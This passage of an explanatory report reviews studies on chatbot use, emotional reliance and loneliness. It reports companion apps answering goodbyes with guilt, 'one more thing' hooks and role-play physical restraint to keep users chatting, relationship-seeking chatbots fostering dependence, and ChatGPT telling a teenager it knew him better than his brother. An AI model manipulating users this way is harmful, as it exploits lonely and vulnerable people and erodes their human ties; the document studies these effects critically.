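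The 300 documented cases can't show how common the harm is either. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in 10,000 has a first psychotic episode each year, whether or not they use chatbots. Among 800 million users that would be 80,000 people, and many of them would probably have talked to a chatbot shortly beforehand. The documented cases could all be coincidences, or a small part of a much larger number that nobody has recorded. To find out, researchers would need to follow similar people with different patterns of chatbot use, starting before anyone became ill, and compare how many in each group developed psychosis.

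## How repeated use can turn into reliance

One comforting answer about a silent friend could start a loop that leads to emotional reliance. The student is upset, opens the chatbot and feels better within minutes. The quick relief makes her more likely to open it the next time she is upset, and because the first conversation went well, she tells it more. She asks her friends for help less often. With less practice, asking them starts to feel harder, so she goes back to the chatbot.

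Researchers have tested most of these links separately, but nobody appears to have followed the whole loop in the same people. There is good evidence that talking to a chatbot makes people more willing to talk to one again, but much less evidence that it makes them worse at turning to others.

### Choosing a chatbot again

In interviews with 18 active users of AI companions, described in HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, people often said they had turned to the companion when they were lonely or grieving, or after a break-up. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, argue that people more commonly start getting emotional support from chatbots by accident. For example, someone asks a chatbot for help with a tense email, complains about the colleague who will receive it, and gets sympathy along with the draft.

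In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, the same team (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) ran two experiments to test whether relief leads people to return. They asked people to recall a significant emotional experience and say whether they would rather discuss it with a human or an AI. They then randomly assigned each person to a five-minute text chat with one or the other, so many people didn't get the partner they wanted. The final analysis covered 944 people. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other.

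People rated the AI's support above the human's only if they had chosen the AI. But talking to the AI made them more willing to choose it next time, whether or not they had wanted it. A user who would have preferred a friend, but talks to a chatbot because their friends are asleep, may therefore come to prefer the chatbot a little more. Right after the chat, the experiments measured what people said they would choose next, but they did not measure whether people came back. The human partners were again strangers.

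### The four-week ChatGPT trial

The best-known study of repeated use is a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, which Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. The 981 people who completed it used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person a version of the chatbot and a kind of conversation. The chatbot used either text, a distant and professional voice, or a more engaging voice. Some participants got personal prompts, such as reflecting on a treasured memory, some got practical ones, such as learning to budget, and some could talk about anything. This made nine groups of about 109 people.

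The trial's four main outcomes were loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use. In the first results, from March 2025, people using either voice version were less lonely and less dependent than people who used the text version the same amount. Early coverage reported that voice chatbots eased loneliness. According to the revised abstract, the assigned conditions had no significant effects, but people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes.

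The early comparison had a weakness that may explain why its result didn't last. The version a person gets can affect how long they use it, so comparing people with equal use can undo the randomisation. For example, lonely people might be the only ones who talk to the text version for 20 minutes a day, while an appealing voice keeps some contented people talking that long too. Among the 20-minute users, the voice group would then be less lonely on average, even if the voice had not changed how anyone felt.

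The finding about heavier use isn't causal either. The researchers assigned the chatbot version and conversation topics, but participants chose how long to keep talking after the first five minutes. Someone whose partner leaves in the second week may talk to the chatbot for an hour every night and finish the month lonelier, but they might have been just as lonely without it. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start wouldn't account for the break-up, because it came later. To find out what heavy use does, researchers would have to assign the amount of use, for example five minutes a day for some people and an hour for others.

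A lack of significant effects doesn't prove that the versions were equally safe. With about 327 people using each version, the trial had a good chance of detecting a difference of around d = 0.22 but could easily have missed a smaller one. Only 39% of the 2,539 people recruited finished the trial, so those who found the daily chats dull or upsetting may be missing from the results.

At the start and end of the month, participants said whether they would rather talk to a human or an AI about personal issues. Shi and colleagues report that in the group given personal prompts, preference for humans fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Among people who could talk about anything, the fall was 5.4% and the rise 9.5%, while preferences changed little in the group given practical prompts. Because the researchers assigned topics at random, the personal conversations probably caused the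 shift. The trial therefore supports one link in the loop, a growing inclination to confide in a chatbot, but it didn't show that this made people lonelier or more dependent within a month. Shi and colleagues note that stated preferences may not match what people do.

### The heaviest users

Averages can hide a small group with serious problems. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) looked for such a group in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a companion paper whose lead authors work at OpenAI. They ran automated classifiers on more than 3 million real conversations to detect cues such as affectionate language, requests for support or signs of dependence, without any human reading the conversations. They also collected 4,076 survey responses.

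Researchers compared ordinary users of ChatGPT's voice mode with "power users", who had been among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on at least one day. Power users showed more of every emotional cue, and more than twice as much of some. But most of the roughly 6,000 power users showed any given cue in fewer than 1% of their conversations. The cues were common only in the top tenth, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of all conversations. Heavy use and emotional use therefore overlap but are not the same, since someone practising Spanish aloud for two hours a day would also count as a power user.

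The pattern in the four-week trial was similar. Participants who used ChatGPT the longest reported less contact with other people by the end, along with more emotional dependence and more problematic use. Participants again chose how long to talk, so longer use may not have caused these outcomes. Among the tenth who used it most, the most common condition was the engaging voice with no set topic, which hints that a chatbot's manner can affect how much people use it.

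Phang and colleagues followed power users for up to three months and found that emotional cues in their conversations mostly stayed level or declined, though they increased in a small group. This suggests that the loop doesn't take hold of most heavy users. The researchers couldn't tell whether the chatbot or events in those people's lives caused the increases. In the survey by Milton and colleagues, young adults who felt dependent on chatbots also differed from the rest in how their use had changed over time.

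### Chatbots made to seek a relationship

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, varied a chatbot's behaviour to test whether it creates attachment. Much as Ogasawara and colleagues did for sycophancy, they shifted the internal activity of a model, Llama-3.1-70B, along a direction that corresponds to seeking a relationship, which includes joking, expressing feelings, claiming to have had experiences and showing an interest in the user's life. A multiplier, λ, set the size of the shift. The model was most sociable at λ = 1, unchanged at λ = 0, and cold and formal at λ = −1. The researchers randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults one of five versions and a subject, either personal and emotional matters or government policy.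 Participants were asked to talk to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The table shows how much higher people's ratings were with the versions that sought a relationship than with those that avoided one.

| Rating (0–100) | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 |
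| Sadness when conversations end | +6.0 |
| Relying on the AI between sessions | +2.7 |
| Intending to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

The relationship-seeking versions also improved people's mood more during a conversation, by 2.5 points, which supports the "quick relief" part of the loop. People initially rated these versions 11 points more engaging than the others, but the gap had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth session. Their effect on mood faded too, and a month of use brought no detectable improvement in emotional or social health. Yet people became sadder about conversations ending, by about 1.9 points a week across all versions and slightly faster with the relationship-seeking ones. Kirk and colleagues compare this to a distinction from addiction research between liking and wanting, in which people can want something more even as they like it less.

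The increase in sadness should be interpreted with some caution because most of it came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. People may feel a little sad at the end of any daily routine they have kept up for a month. But everybody lost access, so that can't explain the 6-point gap between the versions.

Kirk and colleagues also report that 23% of participants showed signals of a developing dependency, meaning that they liked the AI less over time but felt sadder about parting from it. Across the trial, 41% of people came to like the AI less and 68% became sadder about parting, so 28% (0.41 × 0.68) would show both changes even if the two were unrelated. The 23% figure is therefore weak evidence of dependency on its own. The comparison between versions of the AI is better evidence. For every 23 people who talked to a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding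 one, one more showed the pattern, and when the conversations were also personal, it was one more for every 11.

A moderately affectionate chatbot can have these effects. Attachment peaked at about λ = 0.5, and people liked the most effusive version less. Among 100 existing models that the researchers scored, the typical 2025 release scored 0.28, and newer models scored higher on relationship-seeking than older ones.

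In the trial, people who discussed personal matters also felt more comfortable sharing private information than those who discussed policy, and the gap grew from about 4 points in the first week to 9 in the last. Their reliance on the AI was 8.6 points higher on average. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) describes a similar sequence in qualitative research, where users of AI companions tended to express dependence after confiding a problem and receiving support. One felt "really sad that I'm venting to an AI" because there seemed to be nobody else. But *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) cites a three-week study of 118 people who disclosed less to a chatbot over time.

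Kirk's team found that letting some versions of a chatbot use each person's chat history made little difference to most outcomes, although participants clearly noticed. A sociable manner made people feel remembered even when the model had no access to their earlier chats. Shi and colleagues, however, argue that a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations speeds up attachment, and they want limits on this.

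### Assigning daily emotional use

In a smaller study, *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) followed 149 people for five weeks. They assigned 89 of them to talk to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi for at least ten minutes a day about matters such as stress, health or relationships. The other 60 used the internet and AI as usual. Every week, participants rated how much they agreed that they felt attached to the AI.

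Attachment in the active group rose by about 33 percentage points, and these participants came to see the AI as more empathic. This change is much bigger than the one in Kirk's trial, but the study's design probably exaggerated it. The researchers suggested, among other activities, trying to build a friendship or deep emotional relationship with the AI, so some participants may have become attached partly because they had been asked to try. The active group also rated the chatbot they had been talking to, while the other group rated AI in general. Finally, the researchers deliberately recruited many lonely people, who may respond differently from the average user.

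### Less contact with people

The last link in the loop is displacement, which Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested most directly in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and blocked more than thirty AI assistants on their computers. The block lasted two weeks for one randomly chosen group and a single day for the other. The two-week group saw more people in person (by 0.18 standard deviations) and was slightly less lonely (by 0.10) than the one-day group.

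In 7.7% of the written answers from the two-week group, people described asking friends, relatives or colleagues for things they would otherwise have got from an AI. Others thought they had more free time because they used their devices less, which might happen after giving up any app. About 42% reported little or no change in their social lives.

So AI use can displace human contact, but mostly not through the loop. These participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations collected involved relationships or personal reflection. Someone who asks a chatbot how to fix a spreadsheet instead of asking a colleague loses some human contact without relying on the chatbot for comfort. People who had been using AI for longer benefited more from the break, but how much time people usually spent with it each day made no difference to how much their loneliness fell.

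*Living with AI Companions* (2026) comes closer to measuring emotional reliance. It surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with chatbots predicted lower wellbeing, and having less contact with people appeared to explain the link. Participants chose how to use the app, so it is equally possible that people whose friendships were already fading kept using it. Almost two-thirds of the first group did not answer the second survey, though the researchers tried to correct for this statistically.

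A chatbot can also come between a user and other people more directly. The example here is one family's account of a single case. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his family testified to the US Senate about what the chatbot had written to him. According to Shi and colleagues, it presented itself as knowing him better than his own brother did.

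None of these studies appears to have measured whether people lose the skill or confidence to ask others for help. The student might ring her friend less often without losing either.

### Replies to goodbyes

Some companion apps make it harder to leave a conversation. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six apps respond when a user says goodbye. They used GPT-4o to simulate a user who exchanged four messages with the companion and then sent a line such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each app.

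In five of the apps, 37% of the replies used emotional pressure to keep the user from leaving. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 27% for Character.AI and 14% for Chai. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, never did this, so a companion app can work without such pressure. Including Flourish would lower the average to 31%. The most common tactic was suggesting that the user was leaving too soon. Others included implying that the companion would suffer, hinting at something the user would miss, and ignoring the goodbye. In some role-play replies, the companion physically stopped the user from leaving.

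The researchers then tested the tactics in an experiment with 1,161 Americans. Each person chatted with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

| The companion's reply | Further messages | Further seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Wished the user a peaceful day | 0.2 | 16 |
| Had "one more thing" to say | 3.6 | 98 |
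| Grabbed the user's arm (role-play) | 1.6 | 63 |
| Complained about not getting an answer | 1.5 | 55 |
| Asked whether the user was leaving already | 1.0 | 43 |
| Claimed to exist only for the user | 0.9 | 42 |

All five tactics kept people in the conversation. People stayed out of curiosity rather than enjoyment when the companion had one more thing to say, and some replied to its more controlling messages out of anger. About three-quarters of those who wrote back repeated that they were leaving, and many were polite, including one who offered to talk again after eight that evening.

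The paper's main result is that such replies increase engagement up to 14-fold. In absolute terms, the most effective one added about three messages and 80 seconds. It worked equally well after five and fifteen minutes of conversation, so it doesn't depend on an established relationship. A later experiment with 1,137 people suggests why a company might favour this "one more thing" reply. Clingy and forceful replies made people more inclined to stop using the app and to warn others about it, but this one did neither.

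These experiments show that a chatbot can prolong a conversation, but not that it creates reliance, because De Freitas and colleagues did not check whether people came back the next day. The audit also can't establish what the companies intended. A model trained on romantic fiction might learn to answer a goodbye with pleas to stay, even if nobody designed it to, although a company that profits from longer sessions would have little reason to correct this.

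### When a companion changes or disappears

Emotional reliance includes distress at being without the chatbot, and many users sometimes show this distress at once after an update. Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023, after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model, and many users found GPT-5 colder. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study by De Freitas and his colleagues of 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about the two products, covering the 30 days before and after each change.

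The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. More posts expressed sadness and anger about a loss, and users described their chatbot as "gone" or as having become someone else. Among the posts about losing an attachment, roughly 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also used mental health terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope", though these terms don't establish a diagnosis.

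We can't tell from these figures what share of users grieved. Suppose a forum normally gets 100 posts a day, 13 of them negative. If an update prompts 40 extra complaints and changes nothing else, 53 of 140 posts (38%) will be negative. A modest number of very upset people could therefore account for the whole increase. De Freitas also acknowledges that people who post about a chatbot on Reddit are likely to be unusually heavy users. He suspects that the reactions reflect both the kind of people involved and the way companies design the apps.

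Keeman and Keeman report that OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users after the protests, but announced in early 2026 that developers' access to it would end in February. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) documents that some users wrote about losing it in the language of mourning, and some accused OpenAI of cruelty. One user, who called the model Hugh and described it as a best friend, wished there had been a chance to say goodbye.

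That wish may be fairly common. At the end of Kirk's trial, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to their AI, and those who did had reported much more sadness about conversations ending. The odds of choosing to say goodbye were twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single one. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) reports that no platform has deliberately designed an ending for these relationships, so users whose companion vanishes in an update get no closure. De Freitas thinks attachment to an AI can give people a sense of security and is not a problem in itself, but he sees a danger in companies being able to take that security away with an update.

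## What chatbot use does to loneliness and wellbeing

Talking to a chatbot makes people less lonely for a few minutes. Experiments lasting weeks have mostly found no lasting benefit, and the largest found that daily personal chats made people lonelier. Year-long surveys link using chatbots for companionship to slightly lower wellbeing, but they can't establish which causes which.

### Relief within minutes

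De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, randomly assigned people to spend 15 minutes with a companion chatbot, with a human stranger, on YouTube or doing nothing. A further group chatted with the same kind of chatbot but expected a human. Participants rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale just before and after.

| What people did for 15 minutes | People | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
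|---|---|---|---|
| Chatted with a chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Chatted with a chatbot they took for a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Chatted with a person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watched YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Did nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as a person did, though the person was again a stranger. YouTube made no significant difference, and doing nothing made people lonelier. Loneliness fell most among people who believed the chatbot was a person, but only 37% of those told this believed it, and the researchers excluded the rest. The 32 who remained may have been unusually trusting, so this result is less reliable than the others.

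In a second experiment, 314 people chatted for 15 minutes a day for a week with a newer chatbot that remembered their earlier conversations. Another 362 people only reported how lonely they felt each day. On average, loneliness fell from 36.6 before a chat to 30.7 after it, and the chats still brought relief at the end of the week. But loneliness declined over the week in both groups, by 0.9 points a day among those who chatted and 1.4 points a day among those who didn't. De Freitas and colleagues suspect this was because people found the daily questions caring. There was no sign that the relief from chatting built up from one day to the next.

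The decline among people who had no chatbot makes studies without a comparison group harder to interpret. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) mentions a New York pilot programme in which nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot and loneliness fell. Unless researchers compare users like these with similar people who have no chatbot, they can't tell how much of the fall the chatbot caused.

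A third experiment, with 1,381 people, tested whether a caring manner matters. A companion chatbot reduced loneliness by 8.7 points, while an assistant that avoided emotional language reduced it by only 2.1. A third chatbot, which could help only with grammar, unit conversion and simple sums, had no significant effect. People felt much more heard by the companion (71 out of 100) than by the unemotional assistant (25). Caring language probably explains much of the immediate relief, though people also thought the companion was better at conversation in general.

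### Two to four weeks of daily chats

The relief after each chat might gradually make someone less lonely, or it might wear off by morning. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes how Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues tested this with 296 students in their first semester at university. Every day for two weeks, the students either texted another first-year student they didn't know, chatted with a chatbot called Sam, or wrote one sentence in a journal. The researchers designed Sam to act like an ideal friend, listening to the students, validating their feelings and checking in on them.

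Loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a peer, and by about 2% both among those who chatted with a chatbot called Sam and among those who wrote in a journal, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Students felt less negative after chatting with Sam than after writing in a journal, but this did not make them less lonely two weeks later.

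*Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) reports that Sam's messages contained more empathy than the human ones. Li thinks the chatbot didn't give students the chance to care for someone in return. Students expressed much less empathy towards Sam than towards each other. The experiment didn't vary this, so Li's explanation remains a plausible guess. Another explanation is that a fellow student can become a friend or invite you to a study group. A third of the students who texted a peer exchanged contact details at the end.

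The human pairs had a head start because they met briefly in the laboratory before they began texting. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) adds that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. Most of the students were also only mildly lonely, which limited how much the chatbot could help. The results are still compatible with those of De Freitas and colleagues, who asked people how they felt right after a chat, whereas Li's team used a standard loneliness questionnaire at the start and end of the two weeks.

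Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano's *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* assigned 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika or playing word games. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in a broader measure of social health, which includes things like belonging to a community. But with fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed an effect smaller than about d = 0.45.

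Participants who saw Replika as more human were much more likely to report that it had improved their relationships with other people (correlation 0.71 by the end of the study), but they did not score higher on social health. Users who say a chatbot has improved their social lives may partly be expressing how much they like it.

The largest trial found that talking to a chatbot did harm. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI of their choice for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. Osmonbekov reports that 12,365 people took part and that those assigned to chat found the conversations pleasant. By the end, however, they were lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed than the control group. They also ate more meals alone and spent less time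 with friends and family.

Random assignment makes it hard to argue that these people were simply lonelier to begin with. But with about 6,000 people in each group, the trial would have a good chance of detecting a difference as small as d = 0.05. With a difference that small, a randomly chosen person from the chat group would be lonelier than one from the control group only about 51% of the time. So a statistically significant result doesn't by itself mean that the harm was large enough for people to notice.

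It is also unclear why one conversation a day would have this effect, since it need not take much time. Fréget suggests that some chats may reinforce grievances or prolong rumination, leaving people less inclined to go out or call someone. If so, some of the harm could come from dwelling on personal problems every day, with or without a chatbot. A third group that wrote about the same subjects in a diary would help separate the effect of the chatbot from the effect of dwelling on problems.

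In the Replika trial, people who chatted felt a stronger need for company, support or someone to talk to after one and two weeks than people who played word games. On day 14 they averaged 1.94 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.49, but the difference had disappeared by the last day. Talking to a chatbot may have reminded them of what they were missing, which would be good if it led them to seek out their friends.

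The smaller trials don't contradict the French one, because they could have missed a modest increase in loneliness. The trial by Fang and colleagues can't show whether chatbot use increases loneliness either, because everyone in it used ChatGPT.

Therapy chatbots have a different purpose, so these results may not apply to them. Wang, Li and colleagues tested one in a randomised trial with university students in China (*Effect of a Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based AI Chatbot on Depression and Loneliness*). Cognitive behavioural therapy teaches people to notice and change unhelpful patterns of thought and behaviour, so that ideally they eventually need less help. A companion app has no such end point. Evidence that a therapy chatbot relieves depression wouldn't show that a companion app eases loneliness, and the French results don't show that therapy chatbots do harm.

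### What happens when people stop using AI

Zhao and colleagues took AI away from people who already used it, for either one day or two weeks. The two-week block reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations compared with the one-day block. If loneliness follows a bell curve, that would move someone from being lonelier than 50% of people to being lonelier than 46%. Two weeks after the block ended, the difference was 0.16 standard deviations. The longer block had no significant effect on people's emotional state or general wellbeing, and it did not change how much time they spent working.

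People in the two-week group felt better supported by others, and the gap between the groups in daily time spent socialising widened over the fortnight, which is consistent with displacement. Part of the fall in loneliness seemed to come from spending more time with people, and about twice as much from finding that time more satisfying. But this analysis was exploratory, and the researchers randomised access to AI, not socialising, so people who were already becoming less lonely may have started going out more.

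The result provides little evidence about emotional reliance, since a fifth of participants had never used AI socially. The study may also have left out the most reliant users, because participants had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, and someone who needs a chatbot to get to sleep might well refuse.

Drop-out could also have skewed the results. About 26% of the one-day group left before the end, compared with 14% of the two-week group, who could earn an $80 bonus for staying off AI. If the people who left the one-day group were those whose improving social lives had made them too busy for surveys, the people remaining would be lonelier on average. The two-week group would then look better by comparison even if the block had done nothing.

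A rough calculation shows how strong this bias would have to be. The one-day group lost about 12 more people per 100 than the two-week group, leaving 74. To produce the whole 0.10 difference, those extra 12 would have to have improved by an average of m standard deviations more than everyone else would have, where

12m / 74 = 0.10.

That makes m about 0.6, a big change for two weeks. Drop-out could therefore have exaggerated the effect but probably didn't create all of it. Zhao and colleagues also got similar results when they adjusted statistically for who had dropped out.

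Loneliness was self-reported, and researchers had no records to check it against, as they did for AI use. Participants knew whether they had given up AI for two weeks, and people like to think that a sacrifice has done them good. After the block ended, the two-week group reported spending much less time on AI than the one-day group (by 0.43 standard deviations), but there was no significant difference in the ChatGPT records that 326 people shared. The records varied a lot, so a real difference may have gone undetected.

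About 19% of those who finished in the two-week group broke the rules by using AI at some point during the block, compared with 8% in the one-day group. This probably made the measured effect smaller than the effect of giving up AI completely.

### Surveys over a year

Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia up to four times over a year for *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* In any given four-month period, between 26% and 30% of participants had used a chatbot socially, such as for company or advice on life decisions (Hedrih, 2026, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*).

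If a single survey finds that chatbot users are lonelier than other people, it can't show whether chatbots make people lonely or lonely people turn to chatbots (reverse causation). Repeated surveys of the same people can help because a cause has to come before its effect. Folk and Dunn found signs that both happen. People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and people who used chatbots more tended to feel more isolated four months later.

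The evidence that loneliness leads to chatbot use is stronger than the evidence for the reverse. When Folk and Dunn used a broader measure of how connected people felt, feeling less connected still predicted more chatbot use later, but chatbot use no longer predicted feeling less connected. Dunn thinks this is because the broader measure reflects a more stable view of oneself, which a few months of chatting would hardly change. But isolation was measured with a single question, and testing several measures makes a chance finding more likely. Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analysis was exploratory.

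Something else may have caused both the loneliness and the chatbot use, even if one came before the other. The researchers asked about major events such as moving house or a break-up. Break-ups tended to precede a weaker sense of connection but not more chatbot use, so they probably don't explain the link. A slower change might explain it. For example, if the student's friends gradually stop calling, she could become lonelier over several months and also have more reason to open a chatbot. Only 979 of the 2,149 participants answered all four surveys, so the full data may also leave out the people whose lives changed most.

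Yutong Zhang and colleagues studied people who use chatbots more socially, and published the results in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. They surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI, 244 of whom also shared their chats, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026). Just under 12% gave companionship as their main reason for using the app, but this figure leaves out most of the social and emotional use. About half described their chatbots with words like "friend" or "romantic partner", and more than 80% of the shared chat sessions involved emotional or social support.

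At first, heavier use seemed to go with higher wellbeing, and people who took pride in using the app or found it meaningful did well. But among people with few friends or relatives to confide in, heavy users had lower wellbeing, especially if they used the app mainly for companionship. People more willing to share sensitive information with a chatbot also tended to have lower wellbeing, whereas opening up to another person usually goes with higher wellbeing.

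Reverse causation could explain much of this. People going through a bad time have more troubles to share, and people with few friends have fewer people to share them with. Both groups could have low wellbeing and talk to a chatbot a lot even if the chatbot did them no harm.

In *People With AI Friends Feel Worse*, users whose main reason for using the app was companionship probably had wellbeing about half a standard deviation lower than other users. The paper gives the figure of −0.47 as a correlation, but it is more likely a regression coefficient. If only 12% of users gave companionship as their main reason, a correlation that strong would put their average wellbeing about 1.6 standard deviations below everyone else's, which is hard to believe. A gap of half a standard deviation is still substantial, but the app did not necessarily cause it.

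The links were much smaller in *Living with AI Companions*, which followed Character.AI users for about a year. People who were one standard deviation higher in how intensively they used chatbots spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others in person. People who were one standard deviation higher in time spent with others had wellbeing about 0.14 higher. Multiplying the two gives the part of the link that runs through human contact:

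−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02.

A difference of this size would move someone from the 50th percentile of wellbeing to about the 49th. After the researchers accounted for time with people, the link between chatbot use and wellbeing was −0.06, which was not statistically significant.

Although the study lasted a year, it can't establish that chatbot use came before the loss of contact. The researchers asked about time with other people only in the second survey, which also measured wellbeing and current chatbot use. Unhappiness may have led people to stay at home and talk to a chatbot. How intensively people used the app at the start had no significant direct link to their wellbeing a year later.

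Most of the 743 people who missed the second survey had left the website that recruited them, possibly for reasons unrelated to Character.AI. But the people who returned had used Character.AI less and had lower wellbeing at the first survey than those who dropped out. The study underestimates the harm if the heavy users who dropped out were doing badly, and overestimates it if they were doing well. The researchers acknowledge that their adjustment for drop-out can't remove every bias.

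### How relief and harm can both be real

A chatbot could make someone feel better every night and still leave them lonelier after a month. Suppose that the student's loneliness starts at 40 out of 100 and that a chat lowers it by 6 points until the next day, which is close to what De Freitas and colleagues found. Suppose also that she sees her friends a little less because of the chatbot, and that this raises her usual loneliness by 0.2 points a day (an invented figure). After t days, her loneliness is

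40 + 0.2t before a chat, and 34 + 0.2t after it.

On day 30 she is at 46 before the chat and 40 after it. Each chat has lowered her loneliness by 6 points, but she is now as lonely after a chat as she was before the first one.

The 6-point drop in loneliness can be seen by measuring it just before and after a chat, but detecting slower changes requires a trial that compares chatbot users with other people over several weeks. In the French trial, the slower change was an increase in loneliness, while in the smaller trials any change was too small to detect. Loneliness could also fall over time, for example if feeling better gave someone the confidence to go out.

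The student would notice the relief because it follows each chat within minutes. She would hardly notice a rise of 0.2 points a day, and could blame it on exams or the weather. This may be why the French participants enjoyed conversations that left them lonelier. Elizabeth Dunn compares chatbots to potato chips in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. She thinks chips are fine if you are starving and have nothing else, but they don't replace better food.

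By this account, the harm depends on what the chat replaces. The student loses little except sleep if she opens the chatbot at two in the morning, when everyone she knows is asleep. If she opens it at seven in the evening instead of ringing a friend, she misses a conversation that might have done more for her, and her friend misses it too. *Living with AI Companions* raises this loss to other people, who get less company when someone spends time with a chatbot. No trial appears to have compared chats that replace human contact with chats that don't.

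Some reports of such a trade-off rest on much weaker evidence. *Emotionally intelligent AI chatbots improve mental health but destroy real-world social ties* (Petrova, 2026) describes an experiment in which 167 students imagined talking to a chatbot while lonely. Those who read about a more empathic chatbot expected to feel better but less connected to other people. They never talked to the chatbot, so the experiment measured only their expectations.

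### Who seems to benefit

People with nobody else to talk to have the most to gain from a chatbot, but researchers have hardly tested whether they benefit. Dunn points out that university students have plenty of chances to meet people, so a chatbot companion might be more valuable to someone isolated, such as an elderly person living alone. She also warns that severely lonely people may be more vulnerable to further isolation, and considers it urgent to find out which is true.

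The Character.AI survey supports the warning, because heavy users with few people to confide in were doing worse. But this is also the group in which it is most plausible that doing badly led to the heavy use. A trial could assign isolated people to a chatbot, regular calls from a volunteer, or neither, and follow them for several months. If the chatbot helped, but less than the calls did, it would still be worth having where there weren't enough volunteers.

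Heavy use doesn't always go with loneliness. In the MIT survey of companion users, one group had long sessions and high problematic use but was slightly less lonely than average. These users may have had enough human contact that the chatbot added to it instead of replacing it, though the survey can't show whether the chatbot helped them.

A chatbot may do more good when people use it to prepare for contact with someone else. In another study by Dunn and her colleagues, participants thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with an AI, while the others used an AI for something unrelated. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation. The AI's overly positive manner did not affect how they rated the real conversation, though it could have set them up for disappointment. Dunn thinks the main benefit was working out how to begin. The student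 could likewise ask the chatbot how to start a call to her friend instead of why her friend has gone quiet.

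## What companies, users and lawmakers can do

Changing a chatbot's replies is the most promising way to reduce emotional reliance, because the replies comfort users and bring them back. OpenAI's tests suggest its models now encourage dependence less often than they did in 2025, but no developer appears to have shown that users depend less on its chatbot as a result. General warnings do little to stop people following a chatbot's advice. Nobody appears to have tested whether the timed reminders required by some new laws reduce dependence.

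### OpenAI's emotional reliance test

OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model in October 2025. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk*, the company defined "unhealthy attachment" with help from clinicians and trained the model to discourage exclusive attachment to ChatGPT.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test of an update to GPT-5. A second language model checks the model's replies to difficult conversations against OpenAI's policy on unhealthy emotional dependence. The score, "not_unsafe", is the share of replies that contain nothing the policy forbids. It rose from 0.507 for the August version to 0.976 for the October version, so failures fell from about 49% to about 2%.

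If the student writes that only the chatbot understands her and that she doesn't need her friends any more, a reply agreeing that it knows her better than they do would presumably fail the test. A kind reply asking which friend she misses most would pass, but so would a curt refusal to discuss the subject, because it contains nothing forbidden. A high score therefore shows only that a model avoids one kind of bad reply.

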